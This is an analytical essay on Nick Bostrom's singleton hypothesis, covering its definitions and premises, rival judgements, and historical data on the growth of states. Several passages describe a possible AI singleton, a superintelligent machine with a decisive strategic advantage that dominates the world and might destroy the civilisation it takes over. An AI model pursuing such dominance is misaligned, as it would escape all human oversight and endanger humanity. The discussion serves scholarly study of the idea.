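# The singleton hypothesis: will the world end up with a single decision-maker?

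## What does the singleton hypothesis claim?

The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member.

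Today's world is far from having a single decision-maker. Nearly two hundred states answer to no common superior, and several are strong enough to refuse whatever the others demand. A world like this, in which two or more independent powers persist and none can overrule the others, is called *multipolar*. The singleton hypothesis is a prediction that this arrangement is temporary.

### The definition

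In Bostrom's definition, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A democratic world republic would be a singleton if its parliament set taxes for everyone, its courts settled the borders between provinces, and no province, movement or outside power could break it up. A world dictatorship with the same reach would also be a singleton. The United Nations is not one, because it depends on dues from its member states and the strongest of them can ignore it.

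A *world government*, meaning a political body with authority over all people and the force to back it, is one possible kind of singleton. A machine much more intelligent than any human could be another, if nobody could stop it. Even a large population with the same basic values might count, because Bostrom uses "agency" in a very broad sense. But a government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could include many people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, so long as none of them could overturn the order they live under.

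### What the forecast commits one to

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it is "more likely true than not". He does not give a more precise probability.

Because the hypothesis uses the word "eventually" and sets no date, it could still be true if the world is multipolar in 2100, or even in the year 3000. It fails only if Earth-originating intelligent life dies out before forming a singleton, or if several independent powers last as long as that life does. This makes the claim easier to believe than a forecast for this century, but also much harder to test, since no one now alive is likely to observe anything that would refute it.

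The hypothesis is not conditional on survival, so extinction before a singleton forms would make it false. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways in which humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and thought it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%. If, for illustration, that whole 25% were extinction before any singleton, a singleton could form only in the other 75% of cases. For the overall probability to exceed one half, the probability given survival would then have to exceed 0.5/0.75, or about two-thirds. But some of the disasters on Bostrom's list, such as a stable and repressive world government, are themselves singletons and would make the hypothesis true.

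That last example also shows why the forecast is not a recommendation. Bostrom's note describes singletons as potentially good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races. A bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or set it a better example, so the whole civilisation would go wrong at once. Someone can therefore think a singleton probable and still dread it. Its merits affect its likelihood only indirectly, through how people act on their views of them.

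### How the idea developed

A footnote to the 2006 paper traces it to informal remarks that Bostrom published in 2002, but the term is older. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a September post to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and is constrained only by physics and its own standards. He also put forward a "singleton thesis", bolder than the later hypothesis, that a *permanent* singleton would form "in the non-distant future".

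Two months later, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he explained that the concept did not imply unity of mind and had more to do with global efficiency. He contrasted a singleton with the economist Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. A singleton would not waste resources like that, whatever its goals.

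The 2002 remarks are in an appendix to *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom presents a singleton as a possible cure for a particular danger but leaves open whether one will ever form. He describes the danger at length in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If minds ran on computers and could copy themselves almost instantly, those that devoted everything to work and copying would crowd out those that spent some of their time on friendship, art or play. One country could tax the first sort and subsidise the second, but its economy would then fall behind those of its rivals, and the same selection would continue among countries. Only an agency with no outside competitors could keep the policy up indefinitely.

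This argument is about what a singleton would be useful for. Bostrom does not claim that the bad outcome is the default, and he treats what policy to choose today as a separate question, since a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The paper does make a conditional forecast that if the long-term historical trend towards wider political integration continues, "the logical culmination is a singleton".

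By 2006, the claim was weaker than the 1998 thesis in two respects. "Eventually" had replaced "non-distant", and permanence was now a possible consequence rather than part of the thesis. But Bostrom also estimated how likely the claim was to be true, which he had not done before.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps the concept and emphasises a trait that the 2006 note had already called essential, the ability to solve major global coordination problems. Its examples include a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI and an alien overlord. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) proposes that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. If that is right, it changes the balance of risks and benefits in moving towards what he calls a "unipolar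 world order". The paper gives no new estimate of how likely such an order is, so his 2006 judgement is still the one to examine.

### The case for the hypothesis

Bostrom's argument takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2006 note. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. Political units have grown over the course of history, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and now international bodies. Extrapolation of this trend leads to a singleton.
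2. Some foreseeable technologies favour central control, and a breakthrough could give one agency a decisive lead over all the others.
3. Some problems may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top level, and support for a singleton could grow as those problems become more pressing.
4. Once formed, a singleton might last for ever.

He does not number the premises himself or say how much his argument relies on each one. Historical growth, technology and the demand for coordination are separate reasons to expect a singleton, so any of them could turn out to be wrong without undermining the others. They may also work together, as when a new weapon gives its owner a lead and frightens everyone else into wanting a common authority.

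The appeal to history is the only premise that rests mainly on a record of what has already happened. Bostrom relies on *Nonzero* (1999), a book by the journalist Robert Wright, for the trend. Extrapolating the trend is a separate step, because a process can run in one direction for ten thousand years and still stop short of its limit. Bostrom's sentence about the logical culmination in the earlier paper included an "if", and the premise needs that condition.

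The argument from technology contains two claims. The first is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence would make a large territory easier to rule. The second is that a sudden breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building machines and materials atom by atom) would make rivals easier to beat, because the leader could use its superiority to stop them from catching up. A lead in technology or other resources that is large enough to allow complete world domination is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Technology could have one of these effects without the other. An empire might win every war and then prove unable to govern what it had won. Or perfect surveillance might spread to twenty governments at once and make each of them secure at home, which would help to keep the world multipolar.

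Bostrom lists four problems that create a demand for coordination: arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technology, and the kind of evolutionary competition that his 2004 paper describes. He expects that a catastrophe could speed up coordination, and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. This premise establishes a motive to coordinate, but that is not enough, because founding a common authority is itself a coordination problem. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that strategic bargaining might keep some states out of a treaty even if everyone would gain from universal membership.

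As worded, the hypothesis would be true even if a singleton formed and later fell apart, so it does not require permanence. Bostrom thinks a singleton could last if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off every internal challenge. His definition suggests something stronger, though, because an agency that can prevent any threat to its existence should end only through a mistake or by its own choice.

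The note also names two forces that work against a singleton. As more of life and the economy moves online, wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that depends on strong central control. It would do little to stop one that grew out of shared values, which would not depend on reading people's messages. The other force is "enlightened resistance", in which people may recognise that the drawbacks and risks of creating a singleton outweigh the benefits, if they do, and refuse to go along. This is the demand premise in reverse, and both depend on people judging the stakes roughly correctly and managing to act on that judgement.

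The premises allow different routes to a singleton. One is *conquest*, in which one power defeats or outgrows its rivals until none can resist it. Another is *agreement*, in which separate powers hand authority to a common body or bind themselves to rules that none of them can later break. A third is *convergence*, in which separate people, cultures or powers come to hold the same aims, until they act as one agency without any of them having subdued the others. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997, revised into 1998) raises a precursor of the convergence route, a "strong convergence hypothesis" on which all sufficiently advanced cultures grow alike, perhaps because superintelligent machines in each of them discover the same reasons for acting and persuade the local government. But the essay was about whether civilisations on different planets would behave alike, and civilisations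 that behave alike can still be rivals.

### Other published judgements

Robin Hanson reaches a similar-sounding conclusion in *Beware Competent World Govt*, where he writes that he has long worried that a world government "seems pretty likely eventually", in part because people seem so eager to decide their future collectively. He gives no date either. But he is writing about world government, which is narrower than a singleton, and he doubts that one built on existing forms of government would last. Those forms seem to him to become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and a world government would also face heavy resistance. He thinks futarchy could change this. Under that system, which he devised, people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to reach them.

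Hanson could therefore be right and Bostrom wrong if a world government formed and then broke up permanently, without ever having had the power to prevent threats to its supremacy. The reverse could happen if a machine or a set of shared values came to direct the world without a government in the usual sense. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because Hanson commented on the 2002 and 2004 papers and Bostrom drew on Hanson's work on space colonisation.

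In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill finds it "reasonably likely" that a global hegemon will arise in the decades after artificial general intelligence (AGI). A hegemon here is one country or allied coalition that is far more powerful than all the others, and AGI is AI able to do almost all human work at least as well or as cheaply as people. MacAskill expects rapid change after AGI. If AI drives capabilities up at an ever-increasing rate, a small lead could soon become a decisive one.

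His claim covers a shorter period than Bostrom's and depends much more on one technology. It is also conditional on AGI arriving. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition. The chance of a hegemon by that route must be lower than the chance of AGI itself. "Reasonably likely" also need not mean more than a 50% chance.

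The outcome also differs. A *hegemon* ordinarily means the strongest power in a system, which leads the others but may not be able to remove them. MacAskill uses the term for a single dominant military power (a country or even a company), a single dominant coalition of allies, or a global government. A global government would be a singleton if it had the two powers in Bostrom's definition. A dominant country that still had to bargain with a nuclear-armed rival would not be a singleton, nor would a coalition whose members could leave.

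## What counts as a singleton?

Bostrom's definition includes two powers, which one might call *security* against threats and *control* over a domain. Many arrangements have some of one but little of the other.

| Arrangement | Security | Control | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World republic | Yes, if no province or outsider can break it up | Yes, through laws and taxes | Yes |
| World dictatorship | Yes, if no coup or revolt can succeed | Yes, by decree | Yes |
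| Dominant AI that enforces a few background rules | Yes | Yes, but mostly unused | Yes |
| Universal self-enforcing moral code | Only while followers can spot and punish offenders | Only over what the code prescribes | Possibly |
| Hegemon with nuclear-armed rivals | No | Partial: at home and over weaker states | No |
| Loose confederation | No, if members can leave | Little, without taxes of its own | No |
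| Dense web of treaties | No, if states can withdraw | Only over what the treaties cover | No |

The republic and the dictatorship are easy cases because they differ in who decides, not in what the decision-maker can do. Neither would be a singleton if it ruled the world in name but lacked the power to enforce its decisions, for example because a rebellious province had its own missiles.

The AI is harder to classify. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security, or carries out a few other minimal tasks of government, and is otherwise almost undetectable in everyday life. Even if it never collected a tax or drew a border, it would have control in his sense, which depends on what an agency is able to do. But if its builders had made it unable to do anything except stop wars, it would have security without much control. The machine need not be benevolent either. LessWrong's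 wiki page on the subject notes that a singleton might destroy the civilisation it took over. The hypothesis would still be true in that case, since the machine would itself be intelligent and come from Earth.

A hegemon can be very rich and still lack security. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the example of North Korea. Its GDP is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. He thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of world output might have significant leverage over a coalition with the other 95%.

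Some writers use the word more loosely. Zweibelson (2023), writing about military affairs, raises the possibility of a war between those who have a working AI "singleton" and those trying to develop one. If the side without the AI had any real chance of winning, the AI would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Treaties and confederations usually fail on both counts. The International Atomic Energy Agency withholds help with civilian nuclear power from any country it believes is building weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it cannot use force against that country. Assadi thinks that if global bodies could ever enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), members of a confederation can typically leave and veto many decisions, and the centre has no independent source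 of revenue.

### A moral code that enforces itself

One unusual singleton on Bostrom's list is a moral code that no ruler enforces. The code requires followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents have adopted it, the rest may find it in their own interest to join, until everyone has.

A simple model shows why the numbers matter. It borrows a set-up from the theorists Nowak and Sigmund, which *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give someone else a larger benefit *b*. Suppose that everyone has one chance per round to give help and one to receive it. Followers of the code help only other followers, outsiders help nobody, and obeying the rest of the code costs each follower *k*. If a fraction *p* of the population has joined, a follower gains *p*(*b* − *c*) − *k* per round on average, and an outsider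 gains nothing. Joining therefore pays when

*p* > *k* / (*b* − *c*).

If *b* is 5 and both costs are 1, the threshold is 25%. Followers lose by belonging until the code reaches that threshold, so it would need other support, such as conviction or force, to get there. Above the threshold, each new follower makes joining more attractive to everyone else.

This assumes that followers can always recognise one another. If an outsider passes for a follower in a share *e* of encounters, outsiders collect benefits without paying for them and followers waste help on outsiders. The condition becomes

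*p* > (*k* + *ec*) / ((1 − *e*)(*b* − *c*)).

With the same numbers, the threshold rises to 75% if outsiders pass half the time. If they pass 60% of the time, joining brings no gain even when everyone else has joined.

Monitoring also determines how secure the code would be once everyone had adopted it. If monitoring was good, a person who left alone would be worse off. But if outsiders could pass as members half the time, a bloc of just over 25% of the population could leave together, push membership below 75%, and make it worthwhile for the others to leave too. If members could always recognize outsiders, the bloc would need to include more than 75% of the population.

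Followers have to know the standing of the person who needed help, as well as who helped whom, because refusing to help obeys the code only if that person is an outsider. The same problem comes up in research on *indirect reciprocity*, in which people decide whether to help someone by looking at how that person has treated others. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that a rule which judges people only by whether they helped cannot keep cooperation stable once people make errors. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms that can keep it stable.

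Those eight norms depend on a shared record. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework, a central authority records everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. When people judge for themselves from unreliable information, they disagree about who is in good standing, and the disagreements can spread. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that a population may then split into groups that cooperate little or not at all with each other. On a world scale, those groups would be rival blocs. The same paper finds that grading people more finely than "good" or "bad" can restore stability, so a central record may not be essential. But if the code did need one, whoever kept it could decide who counted as a follower, and would have much of the power of a government.

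Bostrom adds that, to count as a singleton, a universally adopted code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. Every state could obey a rule against breaking promises, for example, and still build weapons against the others. A code that also settled borders and contributions to common projects would come closer to giving its followers collective control.

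### Diversity inside, no rivals outside

A singleton need not be monolithic, because the definition covers only the highest level of decision-making. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative or prone to micromanagement, as large bureaucracies often are. A good one might maintain a variety of societies so that they did not all stagnate at once.

A singleton could also allow competition. Assadi distinguishes competition that someone has set up for a purpose from competition that arises from uncoordinated actions. Under a singleton, firms could compete for customers and politicians for votes, but the agency at the top would be able to change the rules or stop the competition.

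A government of the Earth would not be a singleton, however, if independent space colonies were within reach, because they could attack it, arm its rebels or outgrow it. An alien civilisation would pose the same problem. A singleton must therefore have no independent rivals able to affect it, whether or not they are on the same planet. Bostrom accepts that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another, though how long distance could keep colonies independent is a separate question.

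### Three ways to read the concept

Some descriptions of a singleton use a single feature instead of the two powers. Bostrom names the ability to solve global coordination problems as the essential property. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to his 2014 book, summarises a singleton as a single global agency strong enough to solve all the major coordination problems.

A singleton must be able to solve coordination problems, but that ability may not be enough to make something a singleton. If it were enough, even without a single agency, the concept would be much wider. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, dealt with overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves, without any outside power.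 A world that handled all its major problems this way would have Bostrom's essential property. But nobody would have supremacy if the strongest participants could leave whenever they liked.

Another reading defines a singleton by its behaviour. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says humanity would be a singleton if it were to "behave roughly like a coherent agent". This explains how a moral code could count without a government, and perhaps how shared values could, if they made many powers act together. But allies can act as one for twenty years and then fall out, so coherent behaviour does not establish security. The reading may also be too strict, since a world democracy might reverse its policies at every election and still have no rival. *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the reading guide, adds the missing condition when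 it explains "singleton" as "being internally coordinated and having no opponents".

The narrowest reading starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory. Assadi removes the territorial limit to define world government. This is close to Bostrom's security, but it excludes some cases he wants to include. For example, the followers of a universal code might each punish offenders themselves, so no single body would hold the monopoly. A machine might also rule without anyone regarding its rule as legitimate.

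### The American confederation

Even Weber's definition doesn't settle every case. Weber allows others to use force so long as the state permits it, so Assadi finds it unclear whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789) was one state or many.

On paper, Congress had considerable authority. The National Archives' *Articles of Confederation (1777)* gives it the sole right to decide on peace and war, except when a state faced invasion. No state could keep more peacetime troops than Congress thought necessary to garrison the state's forts. Congress also heard final appeals in boundary disputes, and the union was supposed to be perpetual.

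But every state also had to maintain an armed militia, and Congress raised its army by asking the states for men. Congress could decide how much money it needed, but only the state legislatures could levy the taxes. It needed the consent of nine of the thirteen states to go to war, make treaties, coin money or borrow, and amending the Articles required all thirteen. According to the National Archives' introduction, Congress could not effectively support a war effort and had little power to settle quarrels between states. A worldwide confederation on this model would fail Bostrom's test more clearly than Weber's, because Bostrom gives taxation and territory as examples of what a singleton controls.

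The present Constitution gave Congress the power to tax, but it did not remove the ambiguity. Deudney (1995), in *The Philadelphian system*, argues that the union of 1787 to 1861 was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of separate states, because its members had too little autonomy. He calls this intermediate form "negarchy" and dates its end to the Civil War. The federal government could tax its citizens for some seventy years before the war settled whether it could stop states from leaving. A world union might have control for just as long before anyone found out whether it had security.

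### Is the concept too broad?

One objection to such a broad definition is that counting more arrangements as singletons makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world government strong enough to qualify is 25%, that of a dominant machine is 20%, and that of a universal code or set of shared values is 10%, with no overlap. The hypothesis then has a probability of 55%, although each form is unlikely on its own. Someone who accepts it still does not know whether people will be in charge, whether there will be elections, or whether anyone will notice the singleton.

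The objection is especially damaging if the ability to solve coordination problems is enough to make a civilisation a singleton. If a civilisation also has to solve its major coordination problems to survive, every civilisation that survives for long will be a singleton by definition. The hypothesis would then amount to little more than the claim that intelligent life from Earth will survive.

Bostrom defends the broad concept on the grounds that species able to solve these problems may develop very differently from species that cannot. Assadi's account of farming shows what the difference might be. Farming societies could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread across most of the world, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Nobody chose this result or could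 have prevented it. Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

A world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that give their users an advantage but have bad long-run effects. A machine or a moral code with both powers could do the same, since nobody could gain by defying the ban. The different kinds of singleton could therefore all control competitive pressure. If the hypothesis is true, some agency will eventually be able to prevent a change as large as the spread of farming.

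This gives the hypothesis some content, but less than it may seem. Assadi says only that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, observe that a singleton need not have any preferences about the long term. A singleton is also not the only way to restrain competition. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that many decision-makers with different preferences could steer the future deliberately if they had enough foresight and coordination. Assadi adds that defence might become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its competitors, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may have done before ships could reach them.

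For these reasons, control over competitive pressure explains why the concept is useful but cannot serve as its definition. A commenter in Grace's reading group, diegocaleiro, suggested that a singleton might need only the ability to stop evolutionary selection pressures. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton with only that ability would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean. His doubt seems justified, because an agency could hardly stop states from competing in harmful ways if it could not overrule them on weapons, taxes or territory.

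From here on, "singleton" means an agency that has both security and control, a reading that avoids most of these difficulties. The agency need not use these powers often. It must be able to defeat any threat that someone within reach could actually mount. It need not be able to defeat every challenger that might ever appear, because that requirement would make permanence part of the definition. The agency can be a parliament, a machine or all the followers of a code, provided that no one can leave or overturn the order against its will. A world of states that cooperate well but could each withdraw is still multipolar.

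## Does the historical growth of political units point to a single world order?

Ten thousand years ago, people lived in small, independent bands and villages. Today, two governments each rule more than a billion people. Bostrom's first premise extends this growth, from bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies, and finally to a singleton. A singleton would have to differ from all the earlier stages, because every chiefdom, city-state and empire so far has had outsiders it did not control.

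Bostrom takes the trend from Robert Wright's *Nonzero*, which tries to explain it using a distinction from game theory. In a *zero-sum* game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a *non-zero-sum* game, such as a sale, both can gain or both can lose. In the book's introduction, which KurzweilAI republished as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), Wright describes a cycle that he thinks began at least 15,000 years ago. A new technology lets more people benefit from dealing with one another, and they then develop social structures that secure the benefit. As the cycle repeats, societies grow larger and more complex.

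War can drive the same cycle. In *The Long View*, a review of the book, Reilly (2002) explains that two tribes fighting over the same land have opposed interests, but fighting gives each tribe's members a stronger reason to cooperate with one another.

Wright calls the outcome "destiny", by which he means very likely rather than certain. In this sense, a poppy seed is destined to become a poppy, although some seeds are eaten. He accepts that humanity might blow up the world, but if it does not, he expects a new equilibrium "at a level of organization higher than any past equilibrium".

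That prediction is weaker than the singleton hypothesis, since many international institutions that states could still leave might satisfy it. According to Reilly, Wright partly closes the gap with another law, that systems of government tend to expand until they cover the economy. Since trade is now worldwide, government should become worldwide too. But states can also manage trade by treaty, without giving anyone the power to overrule them. A Carnegie Endowment summary of a talk by Wright (2001) presents the World Trade Organization and the European Union as encouraging signs. But both let members withdraw, as the United Kingdom did from the European Union in 2020.

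### The parallel with the history of life

Wright thinks biological evolution has the same direction as human history. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had already described how life became organised at higher levels, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In Assadi's outline, the most complex forms of life were at first single cells, then simple multicellular creatures such as sponges, then animals and plants with specialised parts, and then social groups such as ant colonies and wolf packs.

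The parallel shows that independent units can repeatedly combine into something that acts as one without anyone planning it, so a merger of states would not be a freak event. But in the history of life, merging has never continued until only one unit was left. Assadi points out that no organism has ever included all of life, except perhaps at the very beginning. Bacteria are still everywhere. The top level of organisation rose, but many rivals remained at that level, and ant colonies still fight each other.

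The likely mechanism behind this growth makes the last step, from a few states to one, look even harder. In *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2009) review the theory that large hierarchies evolved because groups fought one another and the better organised groups tended to win. This selection could reduce a thousand groups to a handful, but it depends on competition, so it would weaken as the number of groups fell, and a world state would have no competitors to keep it well organised.

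### Counting political units

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), dates the start of the human trend toward larger political units to about 5000 BC. Before then, as far as anyone can tell, every band and village was independent. In a lecture published as *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (2005), he estimated that the number of independent units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC and had since fallen to 193. Villages kept growing and splitting after the peak, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones formed.

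The modern figure is close to exact, but the ancient one is a guess. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera 1997) cites an earlier estimate by Carneiro that the number of political units peaked at 600,000 around 1000 BC, up from fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BC. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) gives a much lower figure of tens of thousands of tribes and states 5,000 years ago. Even from that lower figure, the number has fallen about a hundredfold, so both estimates show a decline. The disagreement matters more for calculating the rate of decline and projecting it forward.

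The number of political units has also fallen steeply within regions. Michael Shermer, in a 2023 essay for Skeptic, cites estimates of more than 5,000 independent units in fifteenth-century Europe, 500 in the early seventeenth century, about 200 in 1800 and 50 today. China went from at least 3,000 in 2000 BC to one in 221 BC. Shermer does not expect the world to unify as China did. He suggests that the number of units could rise again before it reaches one, as cities take over work that national governments do badly.

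All these counts depend on what qualifies as a unit. Seshat's *Political and Cultural Relations*, part of the coding guide for a large databank of past societies, distinguishes several kinds of weak union. In a "nominal" union, regional rulers acknowledge an overlord but keep their own taxes and wage their own wars, as in Japan during the Sengoku period. In a "loose" union, the centre has some control over military and foreign affairs but otherwise leaves the regions alone, as in much of Europe after the Carolingian empire collapsed. A historical atlas might show either as a single state. For the singleton hypothesis, it makes more sense to count a nominal union as many units, since its regions can defy the centre, and this would raise the count of past units.

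### Measuring the largest states

Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, measured the areas of states instead of counting them. He found no definition of a state that worked for all of the last 5,000 years, so he measured the coloured patches in historical atlases. He compared their areas with the Earth's dry land outside Antarctica, which totals 133 million square kilometres.

By Taagepera's figures, Egypt covered about 0.2% of that land after its unification around 3000 BC. The Achaemenid Persian empire reached 4%, the Islamic Caliphate 8%, and the Mongol empire 18%, in 1309. The British empire holds the record, with 27% in 1920. Russia, the largest state today, has 13%, while Canada, China and the United States have 7% to 8% each.

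These figures involve awkward choices about when one state ends and another begins. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) notes that historians usually treat Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a new one. This labeling is part of the reason North China seems to have produced more large states than Europe. Taagepera counts two regimes that held roughly the same territory as one state unless the gap between them lasted at least 30% as long as the first regime. Such choices affect the number of states counted but make little difference to the record sizes.

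The largest state is only part of the picture, so he also calculates an *effective number* of states. If each state has a share *s* of the world's land, the effective number is

*N* = 1 / Σ*s*².

Ten equal states give an *N* of 10. Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land give an *N* of 3, because the land is as concentrated as if three equal states shared it.

Squaring the shares gives large states most of the weight. This helps historians, because records of small states are poor and leaving them out changes the result very little. But it also means that *N* adds less information than it seems to. The Mongol empire, with 18% of the land, would alone have kept *N* below about 31, however fragmented the rest of the world was, and Taagepera's figure for that time is about 30. So the fall in *N* largely reflects the growth of the largest state.

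Taagepera finds three jumps in the size of political units. The first came with the unification of Egypt, and the second around 600 BC, when Persia's rulers learned to delegate power to provincial governors without losing control of them and used relay stations to speed up messages. The third began between 1600 and 1800 and owed much to the compass and later the telegraph, though he is less sure that it was a distinct phase. There were long reversals between the jumps. In the late 1100s, the largest state was less than half the size Persia had reached seventeen centuries earlier.

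### Different measures, different verdicts

The number of states, their average size and the size of the largest can change in different directions. If one of 100 equal states absorbs 20 others, and 30 of the rest then split in two, the largest state grows from 1% of the world to 21%, but the number of states rises to 110 and their average size falls. The world has moved closer to a single empire if judged by its largest state, but has become more fragmented if judged by the number of states.

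The table compares six measures. The figures for the largest state and the effective numbers are Taagepera's, and the average areas are the world's land area divided by Carneiro's counts.

| Measure | Long-run change | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent units | Down from about 500,000 to 193 | Up |
| Average area | Up from about 270 km² to 690,000 km² | Down |
| Largest state's share of land | Up from 0.2% to 13% | Down from 27% in 1920 |
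| Effective number by area | Down from perhaps a million to 24 in 1995 | Up from 9 in 1925 |
| Effective number by population | Down from about 1,000 to 15 in 1995 | Up from about 5 in the 1800s |
| Share of people under the most populous state | Up from about 7% to 18% | Down from about 37% in 1800 |

In the last row, the 7% is Egypt's share of the world's population around 3000 BC, about 1 million of roughly 14 million people. The 37% is Taagepera's figure for the territory of present-day China, which the Manchu empire ruled in 1800. The 18% is India's share today, according to United Nations estimates.

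Over 5,000 years, the largest state's share of the world's land has grown more than sixtyfold, but the most populous state's share of the world's people has grown only about two and a half times. Early states formed in crowded river valleys, while later empires added sparsely populated desert, steppe and tundra. In 800, the Caliphate was more than twice as large as the Tang empire in China, but it had only 34 million people, compared with about 50 million under the Tang.

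Population is probably a better guide than area, since a ruler gains little power from governing empty land, but it also shows the weakest trend. Taagepera finds that the effective number of states by population fell until about AD 100 and has stayed roughly constant since. One reason is that population has grown fastest outside the old river valleys, which reduces the share of the world's people in the states that began there. In 1975 the effective number was 10 by economic output, 14 by population and 21 by area, so output was more concentrated than either people or land.

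All six measures have recently moved away from a single world order. The number of independent states has risen since 1945, mostly because colonies became independent. Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon (2023), in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, use data on historical border changes to date the shift earlier. They find that states grew in size for centuries, then began to shrink towards the end of the nineteenth century. They attribute the shrinking mainly to ethnic nationalism, which can join territories, as in Germany, but has more often split them.

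There are two replies to this evidence. *Global State Formation*, a paper from the University of California, Riverside, argues that the end of the colonial empires has masked the trend. It points out that each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and that international organisations have multiplied. The point about the leading powers is fair, but it rests on only three cases. The other reply is that the recent reversal is small by historical standards. After earlier empires fell, the effective number by area often jumped back to nearly 1,000. Taagepera calculates that it would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, and Tibet, Kashmir and the Sikh region of India broke away.

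The second reply is stronger. The world has not gone back to thousands of small states and shows no sign of doing so. But a world that settles at 20 or 30 effective states would still be multipolar, so the lack of fragmentation does little to support the singleton hypothesis.

### Projecting the trend forward

Taagepera fits the effective number by area to an exponential curve,

*N* = 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*),

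where *t* is the year AD. The curve falls by the same percentage every year and reaches one around the year 3800. The equivalent curve for population reaches one around 4300, but it fits the data less well (it accounts for 68% of the variation, against 90% for area).

Later work by the same method gives a wide range of dates. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, project a single state around 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Their companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024), uses the largest state's share instead and gives 4400 by area and 5300 by population. Earlier forecasts gave sooner dates. Raoul Naroll in 1967 gave even odds of a world state by 2200, partly because he assumed that there would always be a state as large as the Soviet Union, and Carneiro in 1978 projected that the number of units would reach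 one around 2300.

Even a single curve allows a wide range of dates. The actual effective number by area has been up to ten times higher or lower than the fitted line. If that continues, it could first reach one around 2600 or stay above one until about 5000. The population curve is already far off. It implies an effective number of about 6 for 1995, but the actual number was 15, which the curve predicts for around AD 900.

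Taagepera is candid that "extrapolation is not prediction". He chose an exponential because it is the simplest curve, and he has no model of the forces that would produce it. That leaves open a possibility which matters a great deal for the singleton hypothesis. Suppose the effective number is really falling towards a floor *F* instead of towards one:

*N* = *F* + (*N*₀ − *F*)*e*^(−*kt*),

where *N*₀ is the starting number, *k* is the rate of decline and *t* is now the time since the start. If *F* is 5, this curve is almost indistinguishable from a plain exponential while *N* is in the thousands, and they separate only when *N* gets close to 5. Thousands of years of data from a fragmented world therefore say very little about where the decline will stop. The population series is the one that has come closest to such a floor. It got down to about 5 around AD 100, rose, returned to about 5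 after 1800 and then rose again. Two turning points do not prove that a floor exists, but they fit one at least as well as they fit a slow approach to one.

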